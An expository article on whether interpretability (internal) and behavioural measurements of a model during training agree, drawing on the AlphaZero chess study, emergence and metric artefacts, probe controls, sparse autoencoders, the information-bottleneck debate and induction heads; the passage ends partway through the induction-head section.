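# Whether mechanistic and behavioural analyses of a neural model's training agree

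## Two ways of watching a model learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training sets those values. In behavioural analysis, researchers test what the network outputs at successive points in training. In mechanistic analysis, they examine its weights and internal activity at those points. Each analysis gives an account of when and how the network acquired an ability. Experimental results are mixed both on whether the two accounts match and on how informative a match is.

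### Training, checkpoints and transformers

Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, and a number called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The training program then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θₜ is the weights after t steps, L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, scales the size of the move. A large run repeats this update hundreds of thousands of times.

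Each update overwrites the previous weights, so the history of a run is lost unless someone saves copies along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete working network. A researcher can load the checkpoint from step 1,000, test it and examine its internals just as they could with the finished model.

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer then adds to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the residual stream after layer ℓ as h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ(Attnₖ + MLPₖ), where the sum runs over layers 1 to ℓ and a normalisation step is left out.

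The two terms in the sum stand for two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and brings in information from those positions in those proportions. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace a single head's output and measure the effect. The values the network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations, and their pattern is the network's representation of that input.

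### What each analysis can and cannot detect

Behavioural analysis uses only a model's outputs, through measures such as accuracy, loss, token probabilities and generated text. It takes little time and compute, and it covers many abilities at once. But two models can give the same answer to every test item even if one uses a general rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails on new inputs. Similarly, if accuracy stays at chance for 10,000 steps, nothing may have changed inside the network, or half of a mechanism may have formed without yet affecting the answers.

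Mechanistic analysis can in principle separate these cases. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that intervenes on a network's internals and supports causal claims. A broader usage, more convenient for studies of training, also includes descriptive measures of weights and activations, provided they are not taken as evidence of causation. Mechanistic findings can be incomplete. An investigator who finds one pathway that contributes to a behaviour often cannot tell whether other pathways do the same job, and a structure plainly visible inside a network may have no effect on its output. The work is also slow, and Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a circuit (a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation) explain the choice of one token, while many behaviours of interest unfold over long stretches of text.

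Researchers in this area often use probes and ablation. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a given piece of information from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. A good score shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it. In ablation, a researcher disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see how the network's answers change.

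Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, a researcher might save a component's activation while the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and insert it while the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information that helps determine the answer. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the output shifts as expected. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes such interventions as a response to the limits of probes, which establish only correlation.

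### The AlphaZero study

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) is an early study that applied both analyses to the same training steps. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined when human chess concepts became readable inside its network and how its play changed over the same period.

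AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, which add their results to a running state as a transformer's blocks do. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's outcome. In normal play, a tree search refines these outputs. The team studied the network without the search, over a training run of one million steps.

To study the model's internals, they needed concepts that a computer can score. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written terms for material, mobility, king safety and threats, and programmed 116 more, such as whether a player has a pinned pawn. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, block and checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The probe computes w·z + b from the activations z. Fitting chooses w and b to minimise the sum of the squared error against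 the concept's true value and a penalty that keeps most entries of w at or near zero.

For concepts with a range of values, the team scored the probes by r² on 30,000 unseen positions. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. The human positions stayed the same throughout, so any change in score had to come from the network. The team also probed the raw board and the untrained network to identify concepts that a probe could predict without any training of the network.

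Scores for many concepts stayed low at every depth until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, reports that r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position began to increase substantially only after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 in the blocks after the tenth by 64,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000.

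The network's choice of moves changed in much the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability almost evenly over all opening moves, good and bad. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it came to favour the standard openings. The combined probability of four common replies to the king's pawn opening (1. e4) rose from 20 percent, the share expected if all twenty replies were equally likely, to about 80 percent. The shift to 1. e4 itself took about 10,000 steps, or one percent of the run.

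As a further check, Kramnik studied games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000, which he attributed to a better grasp of material. He found that the main advance between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. The team also modelled the network's estimate of the outcome as a weighted combination of concept scores, and the results fit his findings. Material began to carry weight by step 2,000, while king safety and mobility gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000.

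The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence about the network's internals than it may seem. The weighting analysis is behavioural, since it uses only the board position and the network's final output, not its activations. Kramnik's reading of the games is also behavioural. The evidence linking internal changes to behaviour is that probe scores rose and openings shifted during overlapping periods of training, and those periods are too long to establish which change began first.

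The two methods disagreed in places. A linear probe recovered Stockfish's measure of threats from the network more accurately for a time and then less accurately, even as the network grew stronger. The falling probe score therefore did not mean declining skill. The network may have come to weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or to encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

Training runs also differed in their openings. Four runs of AlphaZero used different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, two of them gave about 90 percent of the probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave more than 85 percent to the older move 3…a6. Yet the concept plots from a second training run closely resembled those from the first. Two runs can evidently acquire similar concepts on a similar schedule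 and still play differently, so no one could have predicted from the probe scores alone which defence a given run would choose.

The study could not show that the concepts produced the openings. McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the network may need to "understand" material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. But a probe may pick up something that merely varies with the concept, rather than the concept itself. In the preprint, they consider changing the relevant activations directly, but warn that this could push the network into states it never normally reaches and give incoherent results.

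Influence could also have run the other way. AlphaZero trains on its own games, and the network that generates them is refreshed every 1,000 steps, so a change in preferred openings alters the positions from which the network learns next. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, used the training history to select positions for discovering new concepts. It went beyond correlation by checking that each concept could help teach another AI agent.

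### Four claims of agreement

"The two analyses agree" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest form of agreement is that internal and behavioural changes happen at the same time. To test for it, researchers set a criterion for each measure and compare the training steps at which the measures first meet their criteria (their onsets). Matching onsets are useful evidence but easy to find, since many things change at once when a network is learning fast. A common cause can also produce them. For example, AlphaZero's learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value after 100,000 steps, not long before several probe scores levelled off. Such a cut could affect internal and behavioural measures together without either depending on the other.

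A claim about order is that the internal changes happen in the same order as the corresponding abilities appear. A match is less likely to happen by chance here, because four changes can occur in 24 different orders. But difficulty could also explain it. If simple internal changes and simple abilities both come before complicated ones, the two orders will match even if no internal change causes the corresponding ability. Testing the claim also requires checkpoints closer together than the changes, and several seeds to show that the order is not an accident of one run.

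Only an intervention can establish cause, and the kind of intervention matters. If a researcher ablates a component in the finished model and an ability disappears, the model needs that component for the ability at that checkpoint. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the ability developed because the component formed. To show that, researchers have to change the training run so that the mechanism forms earlier, later or not at all, and then check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Olsson and colleagues did this in 2022 for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

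Finally, an internal finding may predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Researchers must make this prediction before they test for the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the existing evidence fails this condition because researchers identify a mechanism in a finished model and then trace it backwards through saved checkpoints. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, add that a successful prediction is not in itself an explanation, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining what drives it. Conversely, an experiment may prove that a mechanism is necessary for an ability without allowing researchers to predict when the ability will appear.

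By these standards, the AlphaZero study supports agreement in time, at a coarse resolution. Its evidence about order is suggestive and mostly behavioural. It did not test cause or prediction.

### Open checkpoints

McGrath and colleagues stated that sharing AlphaZero's code, weights or representation data was technically infeasible, so researchers outside DeepMind could not easily extend the study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, cite it among several analyses of training that relied on non-public models or checkpoints, and they built a public set of language models to remove this obstacle. The set, also called Pythia, contains 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Each size has two versions, one trained on a large public text collection and one on the same collection with near-duplicates removed.

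Every Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one at the start, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The earlier suites that Biderman and colleagues surveyed offered at most 30. Biderman and colleagues also released the tools to reconstruct exactly which text each model had processed by a given step. Researchers can therefore resume training from a checkpoint with altered data, as the Pythia team did when they changed the pronouns in the last part of the training data to reduce gender bias.

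The Allen Institute for AI has also published checkpoints for its OLMo models. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. A separate series covers the start of that model's training, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used this series to date the onset of probe scores.

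Different teams can apply different methods to the same saved weights. One team can track word probabilities while another trains probes, and both can plot their results against training step. But they sometimes test different steps. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tested Pythia at steps 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, whereas *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) skipped from step 3,000 to step 13,000. A change at step 5,000 would first show up at step 8,000 in the 2025 results and at step 13,000 in the 2026 results.

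*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled several model families about once every 20 billion tokens, often enough to show the order in which widely separated skills emerge. Induction heads formed over only about 2.5 billion tokens in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, and a change that brief could begin and end between two samples.

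## How the choice of measure creates or hides a transition

Even when checkpoints are close together, the apparent timing and shape of a change depend on how researchers measure it. One score can rise suddenly while another, computed from the same outputs, rises gradually. Measures of the model's internals have the same problem. Two analyses can therefore agree because their measures distort the data in similar ways, or disagree only because one of them uses a threshold.

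### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known argument of this kind concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On many tasks, scores stayed near zero or chance up to some size and then rose steeply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that much of this steepness comes from how the tasks were scored.

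Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, so expected accuracy is p¹⁰. The expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

| Probability p per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
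| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's errors per answer fall from five to two, but accuracy reaches only 0.11. Raising p to 0.99 then brings accuracy to 0.90. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5 a model answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test.

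Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities identified by other researchers appeared under one of two scores. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

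"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" assumes in its derivation that errors are independent. It acknowledges that this is false, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. It also states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

The same arithmetic applies to training steps, because it does not depend on why p rises. However, a jump across model sizes does not imply a jump during training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found that performance on some tasks jumped from one model size to the next, but individual models learned those tasks gradually, with large fluctuations between checkpoints.

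All-or-nothing scoring can also produce a false gap between internal and behavioural change. Suppose a circuit strengthens steadily and raises p, the probability of getting each token right, linearly from 0.5 at step 1,000 to 0.99 at step 10,000. If a researcher defines onset as 50 percent exact-match accuracy, one-token answers reach it at step 1,000, five-token answers at about step 7,800 and ten-token answers at about step 9,000. Judged by the ten-token answers, the circuit would seem to have developed for about 8,000 steps without affecting behaviour, although the output probabilities were changing throughout.

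### Transitions that remain under continuous scores

Some transitions remain when researchers remove the threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance, about 25 percent, until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A Chinese exam set and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese followed the same pattern, while scores on eight other tasks improved from the start.

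Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option began to rise at about the same loss threshold. The Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities (lower is better), improved both before and after the loss fell below that threshold. They argue that a falling Brier score does not always mean better performance. With four options, a fully confident wrong answer scores 2 and an even spread scores 0.75, so a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

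This is good evidence that scoring alone does not explain the transition. But performance rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Du and colleagues also plot scores against loss instead of training step, so their plots show the loss at which an ability appeared but not how many steps it took to develop.

A logarithmic horizontal axis can also make a slow change late in training look steep, because the interval from step 50,000 to step 100,000 is as wide as the interval from 500 to 1,000. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in a model's vocabulary that is visible on a linear axis but not in the loss curve. The result comes from one character-level model with 3.6 million parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

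Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) checked for both problems in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, their study of how a language model acquires grammar. They plotted their results against several measures of how far the weights had moved, as alternatives to training step. They also tried a continuous score instead of accuracy on BLiMP, a test built from pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. This score was the share of the pair's total probability that the model gave to the acceptable sentence, and it gave similar results.

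Another check is to compare models that differ only in their random seed. Near the point where an ability appears, these models can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. A metric with a threshold, such as exact match, could produce this split artificially. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) therefore replaces exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Like exact match, this measure penalises a model that does badly on even one token, but it has no cut-off. The seeds still formed clusters on an addition task, so thresholding alone cannot explain the split.

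The largest swings under a continuous score come from Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They gave models solved problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that subtracts answers 8. On this kind of test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Anyone who tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would have seen almost no change.

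The swings remained when Wen and colleagues plotted the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers. The training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same period. One further training step barely altered the results, so the swings were not noise from the latest update. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, but their tests use only outputs, so they cannot show whether this competition happens inside the network.

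Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the transitions reported in the wider literature. They consider it an open question which of the remaining behavioural transitions reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Averages that hide sudden gains

Wen and colleagues found that a checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another of the same type. Averaging over many datasets would partly cancel these swings. The training loss averages over every kind of text, so it can hide far more. If a model learned 100 small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and each accounted for one hundredth of the total drop in loss, the overall loss curve would look almost smooth.

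Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such events. It divides the loss by example and also by the direction in which the weights move. Let b be a direction in the space of all weights. Movement along b between two checkpoints changes the loss on an example x by roughly

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

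The first factor is the slope of the loss on example x along direction b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature and sum the results over training, which gives a loss curve for each pair of example and direction.

At regular intervals in the training run, the team finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding directions it already has. It later discards those along which the average loss increased over training. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose loss curves along a given direction have a similar shape. The examples in a group may depend on the same skill.

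To test this, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers, a task whose component skills they knew in advance. Clustering output tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. Carries made up at most 51 percent of any cluster, compared with 97 percent of the best cluster found with POLCA.

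This shows convincingly that ordinary loss curves can conceal a skill. The evidence that the model acquired its skills suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues find the moment of greatest acceleration in each curve. They count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if the average of those moments falls after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. 35.5 percent of POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. But even a smooth curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the count measures when the change happened and not how abrupt it was.

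The count also depends on the directions. With random directions it fell to 3 percent, although one cluster was still 90 percent carries. The team chose its directions and clustering settings partly because they worked best on the addition task, so that task is a less independent test.

A second model, with 40 million parameters, was trained on English Wikipedia. Most of the directions the team kept produced at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun and the loss on similar phrases in lists changed in opposite ways, so an average would have largely cancelled the two changes. In English, however, there is no known list of skills to check the clusters against. POLCA also requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models. It adds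 descriptive information about the weights to a behavioural measure but does not identify a circuit.

Averages can also create a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a case where scores on easy questions decline or level off while scores on hard questions improve. The overall score may stay flat for a time and then suddenly rise, even though each group's score changes smoothly. Plotting the groups separately reveals both this error and the kind that POLCA addresses.

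### Probes on untrained networks

Probe scores can mislead at both ends of training. Near the start, a probe may do well on a network that has learned nothing, because random weights still turn different words into different activations and the probe can learn which words go with which label.

The OLMo 2 study *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* shows how much the words alone can contribute to probing accuracy. Its author, Reblitz-Richardson, trained probes to distinguish between paired sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". At step 0, the probes averaged 59 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A classifier that used only the words in each sentence, without a language model, reached 86 percent.

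Reblitz-Richardson ran the same comparison for three other distinctions. Onset was the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 70 percent.

| Distinction | Accuracy from words alone | Probe onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Correct or incorrect syntax | 59% | 6,000 |

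Distinctions that were easier to make from the words alone had earlier onsets. The order of onsets is therefore not enough to establish that the model acquires moral vocabulary first and syntax last, because it could instead reflect how easily the words separate each set of sentences.

Researchers have several controls for this, including the untrained-network baseline that the AlphaZero team used and the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success on new sentences comes from the probe memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the language model ELMo, probes for parts of speech were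 slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but more selective on the second, so the control changed which layer looked better.

Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter test for moral meaning in context. He trained the probe on three types of sentence pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that distinguished the other pairs. In the finished model, the probe scored 85 percent and the words-only classifier 60 percent, so the model evidently encoded something more general than individual words. The probe passed 70 percent on this test by step 3,000, but ordinary probe accuracy didn't reach that level until step 5,000. Two reasonable measures of the same property, applied to the same checkpoints, reached the same threshold 2,000 steps apart.

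### Saturation and fragility

Later in training, accuracy can hide changes because it is already near its ceiling. It averaged 94 percent on the morally loaded words at step 4,000 and 95 percent at step 36,000. The representation might have stopped changing between those steps, or it might have changed in ways that accuracy could not measure.

To distinguish these possibilities, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed a probe's accuracy below 60 percent, which he called the critical noise. A representation with low critical noise is fragile, because a small disturbance makes the distinction unreadable.

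Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed flat, which seemed to reveal a long period of hidden change. By the end, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. The same amount of noise was therefore a much smaller disturbance relative to the signal in late layers.

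Most of the apparent change came from the size of the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size at every checkpoint, critical noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0, and late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones.

He still recommends raw noise values for comparisons within one layer because he considers the layer's scale fixed. The rescaled results cast doubt on this assumption for comparisons over time, because if rescaling removes a decline between checkpoints, the size of the layer's activations has probably changed.

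Another result barely held after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson continued training copies of one checkpoint on stories with morals, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated text. All three reached a probe accuracy of about 75 percent, but the copy trained on repeated statements was more fragile. After rescaling, its critical noise was 1.37, compared with 1.75 for the copy trained on stories. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect could be close to zero.

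### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have chosen, and a sparse autoencoder to find features they have not chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each unit and describe what those texts have in common.

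In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this tool to transformers with random weights. An automated procedure wrote a description of each unit and tested how well the description predicted the unit's activity. Units from random and trained transformers received broadly similar scores. This can happen because the input is still real text, and a unit that responds to one particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

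Given this result, finding many interpretable features at step 10,000 is not evidence of learning until someone has run the same analysis at step 0. The features found in trained models may still be real, since a trained network may also have more abstract features that an average score does not distinguish from simple ones. Biderman and colleagues also point out, in their position paper on training dynamics, that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features. If researchers train a new autoencoder at each checkpoint, a feature may appear or vanish because the autoencoder changed, not the model.

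### The information-bottleneck dispute

An earlier dispute shows how misleading an internal measure can be. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the mutual information between each layer's activations and both the input and the correct label. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a small network, information about the input and the label rose early in training. Information about the input then slowly fell while information about the label stayed high. They called this second phase compression and argued that it explains why networks generalise, or succeed on examples they were not trained on.

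Their network used the tanh function, which maps each unit's input to a value between −1 and 1. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis with other functions. Compression generally disappeared with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. They also found that a compression phase was neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to generalise.

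They traced the difference to the way researchers estimated information, by sorting activations into bins. Suppose 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1, and two inputs to the network give a tanh unit the values 0.2 and 0.3. The unit's outputs are about 0.20 and 0.29, which fall into different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the values become 2 and 3 and the outputs become about 0.96 and 0.995, which both fall into the top bin. The two inputs are now indistinguishable in the estimate, although the unit's outputs still differ.

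Chelombiev and colleagues responded in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by using bins that adjusted to the range of the activations. Contrary to Saxe and colleagues' explanation, they found compression in networks whose activation functions do not level off at both ends, which restored part of the original observation. But the amount of compression varied widely with the initial weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with generalisation, so the results did not restore the general claim.

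Goldfeld and colleagues questioned the measure itself in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In networks that have no random noise and use activation functions such as tanh, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is either constant or infinite, so it cannot fall during training. They concluded that the binned estimates had measured how tightly the activations of similar inputs cluster. This clustering is a real internal change and may matter for generalisation, but it does not remove information about the input.

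In the original experiment, an internal phase coincided with an improvement in behaviour, and a plausible theory connected them. Changing the activation function and the estimator exposed the problem, which more checkpoints or seeds would not have done.

### Reporting rules

These cases suggest some rules for any study that compares internal and behavioural change. Researchers should plot both a thresholded and a continuous behavioural score for the same outputs and checkpoints. They should also report answer length, test set size, and onsets for more than one criterion. If a jump appears only in the thresholded score, they should compare the internal measure with the continuous one. They should plot different kinds of example separately, because averaging over them can hide or create a jump.

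Each internal measure needs a baseline from an untrained network with the same architecture, because only the rise above that baseline can count as learning. Pythia and the early OLMo 2 series both include a checkpoint from step 0, so the baseline is easy to obtain for those models. Probes also need a control task or a test on unfamiliar wording, and measures that depend on the size of the activations need a rescaled version. If the date of an internal change depends on which reasonable estimator is used, researchers should report the range of dates.

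## Comparing dates of change: induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known comparison between the dates of an internal and a behavioural change involves induction heads, a type of attention head. In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic reported that these heads form just as language models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Later work has supported part of that account and revised part, largely because researchers use "in-context learning" for more than one behaviour.

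### Dating a change

Researchers begin by choosing checkpoints. If two scores cross their criteria between the same two checkpoints, the data do not show which crossed first. Interpolation gives more exact dates, but only by assuming a shape for the curve between them.

Researchers then define an onset for each measure. Internal and behavioural measures often have different units, such as a share of attention and an accuracy, so a threshold of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for both. One solution is to use the point where each measure has completed half its rise above the untrained baseline. Choosing a different fraction can reverse the order, since a gradual curve that starts early may come first at 30 percent of its rise and last at 70 percent. Researchers can also identify stages of training from the geometry of the loss, but comparing dates requires a measure tied to a particular mechanism.

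The next step is to repeat the measurement across seeds and date the changes in each run separately, since an average over runs can hide sudden changes just as an average over skills can. The differences between runs are useful here, although Biderman and colleagues point out that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats them as noise. If the behaviour appears late in the same runs where the mechanism forms late, the two are more likely to be connected.

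The test for a lead or lag then compares the two dates within each run. Suppose a mechanism begins at steps 900, 1,200 and 1,500 in three runs, and a behaviour at steps 1,000, 1,330 and 1,670. The two ranges overlap heavily, but the behaviour comes about 11 percent later every time. Three runs are still too few to establish the order, because if both orders were equally likely, all three runs would agree by chance a quarter of the time. With six runs, that would happen one time in 32.

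### Why correlated curves are weak evidence

Instead of comparing dates, one could calculate the correlation between the two training curves. For example, an internal measure might follow 1/(1 + exp(−1.5(x − 3))) and a behavioural measure 1/(1 + exp(−1.5(x − 4))), where x numbers eight checkpoints from 0 to 7, each at twice the step of the one before.

| x | Training step | Internal measure | Behavioural measure |
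|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The behaviour takes twice as many steps as the internal measure to reach any given level, yet the two curves correlate at about 0.95. The internal measure also correlates at about 0.96 with the checkpoint number x. Almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate in this way, even if they are unrelated.

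Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next removes much of this shared trend. In the example, those changes correlate at only about 0.57. Moving the behavioural changes one checkpoint earlier raises the correlation to 1, which correctly identifies a lag of one doubling. Real curves are noisier, and eight checkpoints provide only seven changes to compare, so such a result needs support from several runs.

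### The two-head algorithm

Suppose each word is one token and a model must predict the token that follows "Mrs Patel smiled. Mrs". Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "Patel".

The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Patel" includes the information that "Mrs" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head compares a query from the second "Mrs" with the keys at earlier positions. The key at "Patel" matches because it carries that information, so the induction head attends to "Patel" and raises the probability that "Patel" comes next.

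The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It normally needs at least two layers. In a one-layer model, the vector at "Patel" has no information about the token before it, so its key cannot match on "Mrs".

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this description in a comment published alongside the Anthropic study. His team replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and checked how much of each head's effect on the loss survived. Making the first head attend only to the previous token preserved 99 percent of its effect. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, or to the first token in the text when there were none, preserved about 65 percent. Adding matches on two preceding tokens preserved another 10 percent. The two-head algorithm is therefore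 a good description of these small models, but these rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

### Two changes in one window

Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) covers 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models have attention heads but no MLPs, which makes them easier to analyse.

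To identify induction heads, the team fed each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. The tokens were random so that a head could not score well by using ordinary patterns of language. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came after the current token in the first copy. At the second copy of the seventh token, for example, it should attend to the first copy of the eighth. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to. An induction head must also copy, which means that its output makes the model more likely to predict the attended token.

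The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is negative when the later token is easier to predict, and becomes more negative the more the extra context helps. Loss is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so an improvement of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability.

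In models with more than one layer, this improvement was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

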